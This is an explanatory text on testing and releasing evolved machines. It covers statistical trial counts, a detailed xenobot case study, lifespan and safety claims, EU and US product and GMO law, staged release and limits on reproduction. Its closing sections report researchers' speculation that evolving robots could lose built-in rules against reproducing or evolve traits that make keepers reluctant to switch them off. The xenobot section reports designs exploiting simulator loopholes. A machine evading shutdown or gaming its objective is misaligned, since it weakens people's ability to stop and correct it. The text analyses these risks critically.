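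A test can continue after a failure, but it then needs more trials. The table gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below a given limit.

| Failures seen | Limit 20% | Limit 5% | Limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 22 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 30 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 37 | 153 | 773 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 if it sees one failure. A machine that fails exactly 5% of the time would then have about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

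NIST sets a lower standard of 80% reliability with 80% confidence for response robots. A robot can meet it with no faults in 10 repetitions, one in 20 or three in 30. Touching the robot by hand or giving its operator any help counts as a fault. Without this rule, a repetition could count as a success even if a bystander had to free the robot.

The folding drone's results look less certain by these measures. At an angle where it flew twenty times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. At 30°, where it failed once, the rate could be as high as 22%. Arza and colleagues' description of the drone as robust up to 30° is fair for a research prototype, but a rescue team would want many more flights before relying on it.

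Comparing two machines takes more trials than testing one. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each machine, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). With 20 trials each, an 18-point difference still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the machine with the lower score is better, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). A few prototype tests can therefore detect a large advantage over a control but not a modest one. Recording speed or position error helps because each trial then gives more information than a pass or fail.

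Simulated trials can replace some of the real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get valid confidence intervals. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real and simulated trials saves at most about a quarter of the real ones, and none if the two sets of results are unrelated. For a new body, nobody knows in advance how closely the results will be related, so it is safer to plan for the full number of real trials.

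### One copy or several

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials of the same machine often aren't, because they share its motors, its glue and any mistakes its builder made. *Physical AI* adds that a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous running can make trials alike.

Suppose one copy in five has a badly glued joint that breaks on its first hard landing. A team that builds only one copy has an 80% chance of getting a sound one, and 299 successful trials would then show only that this copy is reliable. Building ten copies and putting each through one hard landing would give the team an 89% chance of finding at least one bad joint.

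Testing several copies several times each is a compromise. If the team runs *m* trials on every copy, and the results from one copy have a correlation of *r*, then *N* trials in total are worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With ten copies, six trials each and a correlation of 0.5, 60 trials are worth about 17. If all of them succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 16%, not the 5% that 60 independent trials would give.

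Which tests matter more depends on the machine's purpose. A team building one antenna for one satellite should test the copy that will fly. A team preparing to make 500 robots should test early copies made from different batches of parts, preferably assembled by different people. It should also run a few until they wear out, because short trials of new machines reveal little about ageing.

A machine built from a well-tested design can still be faulty. ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992), a set of American guidelines, therefore covers testing each new or rebuilt robot to find and correct faults that appear early in a machine's life. These tests can be much shorter than the design trials because they only have to show that the new copy works like those the team has already tested.

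## A complete case: machines made of frog cells

In 2020, computer scientists and biologists evolved small moving machines in a simulator and built one of the designs from the cells of frog embryos. People usually call these machines xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) reports a failed first attempt as well as the one that worked, so this is a good case to follow from start to finish. *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (Kriegman, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, reprints the paper with its full methods, including the reasons for rejecting the leading designs.

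### The goal and the search

The goal was for a design to travel as far as possible in ten simulated seconds. Designs consisted of passive blocks, which represented skin, and contractile blocks, which represented heart muscle. Each design had to fit a grid of 8 × 8 × 7 positions. Each of the 448 positions could be empty or hold either kind of block, which allows more than 10²¹³ arrangements.

The genotype was a small network of mathematical functions. For each position in the grid, it calculated whether there was a block and, if so, which kind. Neighbouring positions usually had similar results, so the bodies tended to be smooth and rounded. This suited the material, because clumps of frog cells also round off sharp edges.

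Each run kept a population of 50 designs. In every generation, the program added a mutated copy of each design and one new random design, then cut the resulting 101 designs back to 50. It selected for distance, for using little muscle, and for belonging to a young lineage, meaning one whose random ancestor had joined the population recently. Favouring young lineages gives new designs time to improve before they must compete with designs that have been improving for hundreds of generations.

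The team ran the search 100 times for 1,000 generations each, or about five million simulated trials. On smaller grids of up to 18 positions, where the team could work out the best possible body, the search found it in every test. This is a useful check on the program, but it is weak evidence of how close the search came to the best body on the full grid.

### The first pass fails

The first simulator placed the designs on dry land and let evolution set the timing of each muscle block. The 100 winners bounded, and were completely off the ground for an average of 47% of their gait. All were made entirely of muscle, even though the search also selected for using less muscle.

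The real organisms could not move like this. They were slightly denser than the salt water in their dish, and part of the underside always stayed on the bottom. The team also could not give each patch of heart tissue its own precise rhythm. It therefore changed the simulator and ran the search again.

| Setting | First pass | Second pass | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | dry land | water, with drag on every exposed face | the organisms live in liquid |
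| Gravity | 9.81 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | imitates buoyancy |
| Contractions | 5 per second | 2 per second | closer to the tissue's rate of about 1, with less momentum to simulate |
| Timing of each block | evolved | random, then fixed for the whole lineage | designs can't rely on precise timing |
| Blocks | stiffer and smaller | half as stiff, five times as long | allows longer time steps |

The second set of winners touched the ground for 93.3% of the trial, compared with 52.7% for the first. They were slower and more varied in shape, and they used passive tissue.

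The team made all the changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Lower gravity alone would have reduced ground contact, since a body leaving the ground at the same speed would stay up 98 times as long. Presumably the drag and the slower, uncoordinated contractions kept the designs on the ground. The team had set out to fix ground contact, so the improvement shows that the changes worked as intended, but not that the new simulator could predict how an organism would move.

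Some errors remained in the simulation. The simulated muscle swelled as well as shrank, whereas heart tissue can only contract. Kriegman left this in because it made the designs faster in simulation, and a design's behavior carried over to real tissue without the correction. The program also gave each body one second to settle before scoring began, but the simulated gravity was so weak that some designs were still sinking to the floor when scoring started. Part of their distance may therefore have come from toppling, as it did for Sims's creatures in 1994.

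### Why the team built the fifteenth design

The best design from each of the 100 runs then went through two filters. In the first, the program made 20 copies of each design, randomly shifted the timing of their muscle blocks, and ranked the designs by how fast the copies still moved. The team chose this filter because Jakobi's work suggested that designs tolerant of noise in simulation are more likely to work when built.

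The second filter went down this ranking and rejected any design that broke one of three rules.

| Rule | Reason | Failures among the top 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The top and bottom layers must each contain only one kind of tissue | the builder stacks tissue in sheets | 4 |
| No gap may be less than two blocks wide | living tissue closes small gaps | 10 |
| At least half the body must be passive | leaves room for cargo or other organs, and saves energy | 12 |

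The team derived the second rule by cutting smaller and smaller notches into real tissue. Notches at least 100 micrometres wide, about an eighth of the body's length, stayed open.

The 14 most robust designs each broke at least one rule, and the fifteenth, from run 52, was the first to pass. Three of the 14, including the one ranked second, broke only the rule about muscle. That rule was mostly for the benefit of future projects, so a team that only wanted a good walker might have done better to build one of those three. It helps to record designs a workshop can't make separately from those the team doesn't want.

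### Carving the design from living tissue

To build the organisms, the team placed tissue that would become heart between two pieces that would become skin and let the layers heal together for an hour. They then carved the result by hand with fine forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. A finished organism is less than a millimetre across and contains about 5,000 cells.

A frog embryo's skin normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that push it through water. The team's early organisms were balls of skin with cilia and no muscle, and all of them moved, in unpredictable directions. Almost any design with cilia would have appeared to work, so the team injected the embryos with messenger RNA that stops cilia from forming. An organism could then move only by pushing its muscle against the dish. This made the test fairer and avoided having to simulate swimming, but it also meant altering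 the tissue to match the simulator.

The carved shape only roughly matched the design. Kriegman compared photographs of a built organism with the design and measured the largest mismatch in each photograph. These mismatches averaged 323 micrometres, or 38% of the organism's largest diameter, so most of the tissue was closer to the design than that. This organism was built by a slower method, in which the builder separates the cells and places them by type. For the movement tests, the team mainly stacked whole sheets of tissue, which is about ten times as fast but less accurate, so the organisms in those tests may have matched the design less well.

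### Six organisms, right side up and upside down

The team built six organisms to the design from run 52 and tested each four or five times, for a total of 27 ten-minute trials. It also ran 25 one-minute simulations of the design, each with different random timing.

Kriegman sorted the possible directions of travel into forward, backward, left and right. Five of the six organisms moved forward, as the simulator had predicted. The sixth barely moved, and although it did edge forward, Kriegman counted it as a failure. If each organism had picked one of the four directions at random, the chance of at least five successes would have been

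6 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁶ ≈ 0.005

This calculation rightly counts six organisms instead of 27 trials.

The team then turned the organisms upside down for another 22 trials. Four had five trials each, and the other two had only one each because they hardly moved. The design covered much less distance upside down, both in simulation and in the dish. Only one of the six organisms still made noticeable progress, probably because its muscle lay too close to its back.

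Kriegman and colleagues give a probability below 0.0001 that the drop in the real organisms was due to chance. This figure is too small because their test, unlike the test of direction, treats repeated trials of the same organism as separate results. With one result per organism, the same test could not give a value below 1/64, or about 0.016. That is still reasonable evidence, and the difference was large.

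The upside-down test shows that the muscle's position matters, but not that evolution found a better shape than a person would have. Any body with muscle only on its underside might stop moving when turned over. A plain disc with muscle underneath would have been a useful second control.

The team tested only this one design so closely, and the simulation and the real machine agreed in direction, not speed. The simulated muscle beat about twice as fast as the real tissue, so even matching speeds would have been hard to interpret.

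### Pushing, carrying and throwing

The team also searched for designs that could move an object, and found more loopholes like those Lehman and colleagues collected. In the pushing task, a design could score by falling onto the object and knocking it forward, so the team lengthened the trial from 10 to 30 seconds to make steady pushing worth more.

To prevent dragging in the carrying task, the program ended a trial if the object sank into the simulated floor. But the object was so light that it could slide along the floor without sinking in, and the search produced designs that dragged it. The team then required the body to enclose the object completely.

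No design could throw an object until the team let timing evolve again and rewarded bodies with a large surface area for their volume, which encouraged limbs. Three of five runs then produced throwers, but these were made entirely of muscle and failed the build filter. Random timing had made the walkers easier to transfer, but it did not suit tasks that need coordination.

The team did not build any of the designs evolved for these tasks, but it observed that groups of 10 to 15 real organisms swept particles of dye into piles within a day. Dye in a dish without organisms stayed where it was.

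### Organisms that assemble copies

A year later, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, replaced the particles with loose frog stem cells. This time the organisms were balls of about 3,000 skin cells that swam with their cilia. They had no muscle, and no computer had designed them.

The team put 12 of these balls into a dish with tens of thousands of loose cells. The balls pushed some of the cells into piles as they swam. The cells in a pile stuck together, and a pile of at least roughly 50 cells could grow cilia and become a small swimmer in about five days. Unlike in ordinary reproduction, the parent balls did not grow or divide, but no offspring formed when the team left them out.

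The offspring could do the same with fresh cells, but each generation had fewer and smaller members than the last, until the new ones were too small to swim. Four of five trials produced one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a parent shape that would keep the process going longer. The score was

*f* = *g* + *s*/*p*

where *g* is the number of generations completed, *s* is the size of the largest pile at the end, and *p* is the size a pile needs to become an offspring, which the team set at 108 simulated blocks. A group that completed one generation and then built a pile of 54 blocks would score 1.5. Without the fraction, nearly every random shape would have scored zero.

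The search often arrived at a C shape, like a doughnut with a piece missing, which catches loose cells in its opening. The team carved this shape from real tissue and ran three trials, which produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the first trial early.

This is promising evidence for the C shape, especially since it reached four generations with 91 loose cells per square millimetre, while the balls needed 150 to reach two generations. But there were only eight trials in total, and the team took extra precautions against fungus in the last two trials with C-shaped parents.

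The offspring of C-shaped parents were ordinary balls, so the organisms did not copy the evolved shape. The shape seems to have helped by making the first generation of offspring larger. Across the eight trials, the size of that generation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of generations that followed.

Replication also required a lot of help:

- Each round needed a new supply of loose stem cells, which the team prepared from 30 embryos at a time.
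- The dish had to be clean and stay still at 20 °C for 20 hours. The team even turned off the microscope lamp, because its heat stirred the water.
- The offspring then needed five or six days at 14 °C, in clean salt water with an antibiotic.
- A person had to separate the offspring from their parents, wash away leftover cells and move the 12 largest to the next dish.

Douglas Blackiston, who built the organisms, told EMBS, a society for biomedical engineers, that the starting conditions were "artificially set by us".

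The paper also forecasts that replicating organisms could do a growing amount of useful work, such as joining the parts of tiny electrical circuits. In a simulation, the number of completed connections grew roughly with the square of time. The forecast assumes a growing supply of stem cells and circuit parts, and that something keeps dividing the offspring between new dishes.

### What the simulator left out

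The 2020 simulator represented living tissue as elastic blocks that either pulsed in a fixed rhythm or did nothing. Real heart cells respond to one another, and in the built organisms they began to contract together. The design did not require this, but it helped the organisms move. Week-old organisms also closed cuts within ten minutes. The simulator did not predict either of these useful behaviours, and it could also fail to predict harmful ones.

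Later findings do not all concern the same kind of organism, and the makers disagree about what "xenobot" means. In a table of definitions in *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman treats the word as another name for reconfigurable organisms, while Blackiston avoids it as nontechnical. *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) showed that such organisms can carry a protein that records exposure to a particular colour of light. The researchers added that protein deliberately, but a study of gene activity found changes that nobody had designed.

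In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest kind of xenobot, a ball of skin cells with cilia that nobody had carved or modified. They compared its RNA, which shows which genes are active, with that of frog embryos of the same age. After setting aside differences they could explain by the xenobots being made only of skin, they found 537 genes that were more active in the xenobots, including genes involved in stress, immunity, metabolism and the sensing of sound. The saltier water was probably not the cause, since raising embryos in it changed the activity of only six genes.

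The study also reports that, on average, gene activity varied about twice as much between individual xenobots as between individual embryos. This is less certain, because the team estimated individual variation from three pools of 50 xenobots and three pools of ten embryos. The usual method is to multiply the variation between pools by the square root of the pool size, which is about 7.1 for the xenobots and 3.2 for the embryos. If the team did this, they also magnified any variation that came from handling the samples, and did so more than twice as much for the xenobots as for the embryos.

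The genes for sensing sound led Pai and colleagues to vibrate the dish 300 times a second. Seven mature xenobots, which had been swimming in circles, switched to straighter paths and reached higher speeds, then went back to circling when the vibration stopped. Nine young xenobots without cilia did not move, so the vibration was not simply shaking the mature ones along.

Five embryos did not respond either, but to keep their muscles still, the team had given them a drug that also blocks sensory responses. This result shows that vibration does not directly speed up cilia, but it does not show whether an undrugged embryo would respond. The experiment also did not test whether the more active genes caused the response.

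Whatever its cause, the vibration result matters to engineers because a pump near the dish could change how these organisms move, much as a soldering iron affected some of Layzell's evolved circuits. Varying friction or muscle timing in the simulator would not have revealed this. But the 2020 design moved by muscle, so it might not respond the same way.

### How well the safety claims hold up

The makers of xenobots have described them as short-lived, dependent on the food they carry and biodegradable. The evidence that they are short-lived in the laboratory is fairly good. The 2021 paper reports that the swimming balls typically last 10 to 14 days before they shed cells and deteriorate, as the energy stored in the original egg runs out.

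Some public statements were more definite. Cook, the editor of the bioethics site BioEdge, repeats a quotation in which Josh Bongard says that after seven days "they're just dead skin cells". But the organisms that healed their cuts in the 2020 study were already a week old, and they survived the experiment. Pai and colleagues describe the seventh day as the peak of health and movement for their simpler xenobots. Bongard may have been counting from a later point, but a safety assessment should not assume that xenobots die within seven days.

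The organisms lived without added food, so their lifespan in the laboratory shows how long their own energy supply lasts. They might live longer where they can absorb nutrients from the water. The laboratory also kept them cool, in clean salt water with an antibiotic. In a pond, microbes might kill them sooner, and a different temperature could change how fast they use their energy.

The claim that the organisms degrade harmlessly has the least evidence behind it. Frog cells can decay, but the 2020 paper calls the organisms nontoxic without reporting a toxicity test. Saying that they shed cells and deteriorate doesn't establish how long the fragments survive or what happens to an animal that eats them. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) examined ageing more closely, following 36 small machines made from human cells for 35 days and measuring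 how they shrank. The larger ones lasted longer, so a lifespan measured on small organisms may not apply to bigger ones. But the study tracked visible decline, not whether the remains were harmless.

An organism's short life is less reassuring if it can replicate, because a group can outlast its members. In 2020, the team described reproduction as an ability that engineers might add. A year later, the same four researchers reported that unmodified frog cells could already replicate if someone supplied loose cells. A person also had to move the offspring, and these two requirements are better evidence against uncontrolled spread than the lifespan of one organism. Michael Levin, one of the four, called public fear "not unreasonable" in a statement about the first xenobots quoted by Scientific American, and said that unintended consequences were to be expected.

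## Deciding whether a design may be released

A failure in the laboratory delays the team, but a failure after release can hurt people who never agreed to take part in a test, and the makers may be unable to get the machine back. When deciding whether to release a design, what the machine can do and whether anyone can undo its effects matter more than how the search found the design.

### Seven questions for a reviewer

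The table applies the questions to an evolved antenna on a mast, a walking robot on public land, and a xenobot, a small construct of frog cells, in a pond. The pond case is hypothetical because the makers of the xenobots have tested them only in laboratory dishes.

| Question | Fixed antenna | Walking robot | Frog-cell construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team recover it? | Yes | Usually, if it carries a locator | Not reliably, as it is under 1 mm across |
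| How long does it last? | Years | Hours per charge, but years as an object | About two weeks in a clean dish; unknown in a pond |
| Can it reproduce or change? | No | Only its software, if it keeps learning or receives updates | It heals, and it has made copies only when people supplied loose cells |
| What does it leave behind? | Metal | Plastic, metal and a battery | Cells, frog DNA and any microbes it carried |
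| What might it harm? | Other radio users | Pedestrians, cyclists and dogs | Animals that eat it or catch a disease from it |
| Who can stop it? | Whoever controls the transmitter | A supervisor, or a bystander with access to a stop button | Nobody |
| Who is liable? | Its operator or manufacturer | Its manufacturer for defects, its operator for careless use | Probably whoever released it |

An unfavorable answer to one of these questions need not prevent a release. NASA could not retrieve its evolved antennas from orbit, but they were bent wires that could not reproduce or move by themselves. A robot can knock somebody over, but a supervisor can stop it and retrieve it. Although the construct is the weakest of the three machines, it is the hardest to approve because nobody could retrieve it and nobody has measured how long it would survive.

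Using frog cells makes the release decision harder. In the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Kriegman points out that frog constructs survive in fresh water without food. Constructs made from mammalian cells would need nutrients, growth factors and a precise level of carbon dioxide, so they would probably die soon after reaching a pond. This would make an accidental release safer, but it would also prevent them from doing any job in the pond.

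Test results also carry over less reliably from one living construct to the next. Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024) note in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* that two robots combining living and engineered parts may not be even nominally identical, even if they were made by the same process. A reviewer should therefore ask how much the copies vary, as well as how the tested ones behaved.

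If nobody has measured something, the accurate answer is "unknown". A team can accept some unknowns if it can recover every copy of the machine, because it can then stop the release and find out more. If it can't recover them all, an unknown lifespan is a good reason to refuse release.

### Duties that apply however a machine was designed

Product law has no exemption for designs produced by an algorithm. In the EU, the main law for a walking robot will soon be the Machinery Regulation. It came into force in July 2023, but most of it applies only from 20 January 2027. Machines that reach the market before then must comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

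Under the regulation, a manufacturer has to demonstrate that the machine meets essential health and safety requirements, even if its engineers can't explain the evolved design. They have to show, for example, that an evolved leg won't crush a hand. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the manufacturer then draws up a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and supplies instructions that users can easily understand.

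The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of higher-risk product that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This category depends on how a component behaves rather than how it was designed, so it does not include a leg whose shape came from an evolutionary search. It probably does include a collision detector that keeps learning after sale. A detector that learned in the factory and no longer changes is harder to classify, and a manufacturer should get advice before assuming that it can do the assessment itself.

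Some of the new requirements suit a walking robot well. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, describes the rules for autonomous mobile machines. A supervisor must be able to receive alerts from the machine, and to stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also travel safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. A public path has no fence, so the robot would have to detect obstacles.

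According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, the manufacturer must also identify the software the machine needs to operate safely, and the machine must record every intervention in that software, authorized or not. After an accident, this record would help show which controller the robot was running. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has separately required makers of connected products to report security problems (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026).

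Someone who alters a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan, and so creates a new hazard that requires further protection, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. This matters for modular robots because a customer who bolts a sixth leg onto a five-legged robot may legally become the manufacturer of a new machine.

The EU rules exempt machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories. A prototype on a public path is outside the laboratory, so the team should assume that the exemption no longer covers it.

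If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer can be liable even without having been careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older liability rules cover products already on sale by then.

The United States relies more on regulation after sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, most consumer products need no federal approval before sale. But a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The company may first take a short time to investigate an unclear report. The commission can seek a recall, and the company cannot avoid one by showing that the robot performed well in simulation.

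An antenna has no moving parts, so it is not machinery. Rules on radio interference apply to the transmitter it is part of, and the owner of the mast is responsible for keeping it from falling on anyone.

### Is an unmodified living construct a GMO?

The EU controls the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) through the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001). Anyone planning a release must first assess the risks to health and the environment, then notify a national authority and obtain its consent. If somebody releases a GMO without authorization, the country concerned must end the release, repair the damage if necessary and inform the public.

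These duties apply only to genetically modified organisms. The directive defines an organism as "any biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". An organism is genetically modified if someone has altered its genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination.

#### Is it an organism?

A construct carved from ordinary frog tissue can't mate or lay eggs, but its cells may be able to divide, and some xenobots have assembled copies of themselves from loose cells. The directive doesn't define "biological entity" or specify whether assembling copies from supplied cells counts as replication.

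The team calls its constructs "reconfigurable organisms", but Blackiston, who built them, does not consider them organisms by any definition, so the makers' terms don't settle whether they are. Australia's law is clearer, because its definition of an organism also includes any biological entity that is "viable". A living construct would meet that definition even if it could never reproduce.

In the 2011 *Bablok* case, which concerned honey containing pollen from genetically modified maize, the EU's Court of Justice held that pollen that could no longer reproduce or transfer its genetic material was not a GMO. *Biological Entity* (Bouchaut and Asveld, 2025), a report for the Dutch government, cites the case to show that what the material can do matters more than whether it is a complete organism. By that reasoning, a construct whose cells had lost the ability to divide or pass on genes would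 fall outside the directive. A team would have to demonstrate that loss, which is difficult with tissue that can heal.

#### Has anyone modified it genetically?

Cutting and stacking tissue moves cells without changing their genetic material. On a plain reading, a construct of cells with unaltered genomes is therefore not a GMO, even if it is an organism. Pai and colleagues say their xenobots form without transgenes, which are genes introduced from another organism. The changes they found in gene activity don't alter this conclusion, because the cells were using the same genes differently.

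The walking xenobots of 2020 are a slightly harder case because the team injected the embryos with messenger RNA to stop cilia from growing. Messenger RNA carries instructions for making a protein. Cells break it down, and it does not normally enter the genome or pass to later generations.

An annex to the directive lists techniques that count as genetic modification, including introducing heritable material into an organism and inserting nucleic acids that can keep propagating in their host. Ordinary messenger RNA fits neither description, so the better argument is that temporary RNA does not make the construct a GMO. But the list is not exhaustive, and the directive does not define "genetic material", so a regulator could argue that the embryo was modified while the RNA lasted.

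RNA that copies itself would raise a more serious question. The Dutch ministry that commissioned Bouchaut and Asveld's report chose self-replicating RNA and infectious RNA as two of its borderline cases. Inf'OGM's *The European Union discusses its definition of a GMO* reports that the Dutch government has also studied how EU countries interpret the definition of a GMO. National authorities may therefore give a team different answers.

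The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers laboratory work and counts cultured animal and plant cells as micro-organisms. A proposed EU Biotech Act would add a definition of micro-organism that excludes cultured cells to the release directive, according to Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society. The release directive might still cover a living construct, because it applies to organisms of every size.

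#### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol is an international agreement mainly about moving modified organisms between countries. Its definition of a living organism explicitly includes sterile organisms, so being unable to breed would not by itself exclude a construct.

To count as *modified*, the organism must have a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. The protocol counts injecting nucleic acid directly into cells as modern biotechnology, so the status of a construct injected with messenger RNA is harder to decide than under the EU directive. The technique qualifies, but it is doubtful that the injection produces a novel combination of genetic material, particularly once the cells have broken down the RNA. A construct that received no RNA or DNA would not qualify as modified.

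#### The US agencies

The United States is not a party to the protocol and has no single law on GMOs. Three agencies apply older laws to different products:

- **The Department of Agriculture** regulates modified organisms that could be plant pests. A federal court struck down its 2020 revision of these rules in December 2024, which brought back the earlier version. A frog-cell construct is an unlikely plant pest under either.
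- **The Environmental Protection Agency** reviews new micro-organisms that combine genetic material from different genera. Its definition of a micro-organism excludes animals, though it could have authority over a construct that somebody sold to kill pests.
- **The Food and Drug Administration** regulates intentional changes to an animal's genomic DNA through its powers over animal drugs. An unaltered genome has no such change. Injected RNA could raise a separate question about whether the RNA itself is a drug, and whether the construct is an animal.

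None of these rules clearly requires permission to put an unmodified construct in a pond. Wildlife law might be a bigger obstacle. The EU lists the African clawed frog as an invasive species and bans its release, and several US states restrict it. The EU's definition covers parts of an animal that might survive and reproduce, so the argument over replication would arise again.

| Statement | Status |
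|---|---|
| Releasing a GMO in the EU requires a risk assessment and consent | Settled |
| A GMO must have altered genetic material | Settled |
| Rearranging cells with unaltered genomes does not create a GMO | Interpretation, but the plain reading |
| A construct that assembles copies from supplied cells is an organism | Unsettled |
| Temporary messenger RNA does not create a GMO | Interpretation; stronger under the EU directive than under the protocol |
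| US biotechnology rules do not cover a construct with no added DNA or RNA | Interpretation, depending partly on its intended use |

A construct can fall outside GMO law and still do harm. *Regulatory review and governance gaps for genetically engineered microbes* lists gene transfer to other species and consumption by wildlife or people among the risks of modified microbes. Consumption is also a risk with unmodified constructs, so a reviewer should require a study of it even when GMO law does not apply.

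### Releasing in stages

A team can reduce the risk of a wrong decision by loosening the restrictions on a design in small steps. The EU's rules for GMOs allow for this, with separate procedures for contained work, trial releases and products on the market. The example below uses limits a team might set for itself.

| Stage | Walking robot | Living construct | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratory | Runs behind a screen | Lives in closed dishes of sterilized and untreated pond water | The robot ignores a stop command, or a construct outlives the predicted limit |
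| Contained outdoor site | Walks in a fenced yard with trained staff | Lives in a covered tank with pond mud and no outflow | The robot crosses the boundary, or anyone finds a construct outside the tank |
| Limited trial | Uses one path at set hours, with a supervisor for each robot | Lives in an isolated pond that the team can drain and treat | The robot injures anyone, or the number of constructs rises |
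| Wider use | Works in more places, with one supervisor for several robots | Lives in a few similar ponds, one added at a time | A new kind of failure appears, or monitoring stops working |

Each stage should last long enough for the failure it is meant to reveal to occur. A two-week trial cannot show that a robot's battery is safe after a winter outdoors, and a team that stops looking for constructs on day 14 cannot learn whether any survive to day 30.

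The team should write the stop conditions as measurements before the stage begins. "Stop if a robot loses contact for ten seconds within five metres of a person" leaves less room for argument than "Stop if there are safety concerns" when the team may need to stop quickly. Somebody who doesn't depend on the project's success should have the authority to stop the stage.

#### Monitoring a pond

A team can search a pond and find no living constructs even when many remain. Suppose the pond contains 100 constructs, spread evenly, and the team examines 1% of the water. Each construct has a 99% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance of finding none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Even with 298 constructs, the team would miss them all about one time in 20. Finding none therefore shows only that the pond contains fewer than about 300, at 95% confidence.

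The true number could be higher, because constructs may gather in the mud while the team samples open water. The team can test its method by putting a known number of dead, dyed constructs into a similar tank and counting how many it finds.

DNA tests would help only partly. They could detect clawed-frog DNA in a pond without clawed frogs, but they could not show whether it came from a living construct or a dead one. Adding a genetic marker would make the construct easier to trace but would also make it a GMO. A team that avoids genetic modification to escape regulation may therefore make its constructs harder to monitor.

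#### Recalling a robot

A plan for recalling robots needs a list of where each robot is, a way to stop it, and somebody to collect it. The team should rehearse the recall without warning the operators. If the team can locate only 46 of 50 robots during a rehearsal, it should not release another 450.

A robot that stops when it loses a regular signal is usually safer than one that stops only when it receives a command, because a broken radio then causes a stop instead of preventing one. But stopping can also be dangerous. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors may fall on a child, and one that freezes halfway across a road may cause a crash. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to send the robot to a safe position as well as switch it off.

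Recalling the pond construct would mean draining or treating the pond, which could kill everything else in it. The team should count that damage as part of the risk before the trial, since it will have no less harmful way to remove the construct afterwards.

### Physical limits on reproduction

A physical limit on reproduction is something the machine needs to reproduce but cannot get, such as a motor that only one factory makes. A promised limit, such as "the robots will ask permission before reproducing" or "the operator will shut them down", depends on software or people continuing to behave as intended.

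The difference matters most when the machines evolve after release. Suppose a rule against unauthorized reproduction is part of each robot's genotype, and one offspring in 10,000 loses it by mutation. Among 10,000 offspring, there is a 63% chance that at least one has lost the rule. If that robot can get the parts it needs, it will reproduce more than those that still have the rule, and selection will spread the fault. A limit set by a missing part, such as a motor, can't be lost this way, because a mutation in software can't supply the part.

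In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues propose restricting reproduction to central facilities, where staff could count the robots, limit daily production and test each new robot. A switch at the facility could end reproduction, although it wouldn't stop the robots already outside. They also suggest making every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply people control.

They also consider giving robots a built-in reluctance to reproduce independently, but warn that evolution could change it, so staff would have to check that every new robot still had it. The central facility is the stronger safeguard because it works even when that check fails.

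Physical limits still depend on the surroundings. A robot that needs a certain motor can't multiply in a forest, but it might in a warehouse full of spare parts. To multiply, the xenobots needed a dense supply of loose stem cells, which an ordinary pond doesn't have. This limit is better protection than a laboratory's promise never to supply the cells again, but a team should test it in pond water with frog spawn nearby.

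A small amount of reproduction need not lead to unlimited growth. If each machine produces an average of 0.5 successors, 100 released machines lead to about 200 in total, including the originals. At 0.9 successors, the total is about 1,000. At 1.1, the population keeps growing, and the twentieth generation has about 670 machines. An estimate of 0.9 is too close to 1 to justify a release, especially if it comes from a laboratory and the pond where the machines would be released might be warmer or richer in food.

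### Do evolving and living machines need new rules?

Eiben and colleagues argue that robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world would need controls that present robots do not. Engineers would design a process that keeps producing different robots, rather than the individual robots that reach the public, so approving one generation would give little assurance about the robots ten generations later.

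They describe three dangers. Robots could multiply until they used up local resources, or evolve harmful ways of doing their job, such as dismantling houses for the stones. They could also become so capable that people handed decisions over to them. The second danger has the most evidence behind it and the third has the least. Researchers already see the second kind of problem in simulation when goals are badly stated.

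People may also hesitate to use the controls. Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots could evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, which would make their keepers reluctant to switch them off. The robots wouldn't need to plan this, because those that people spared would leave more offspring. This is a good reason to let somebody who doesn't work with the robots every day decide whether to stop them.

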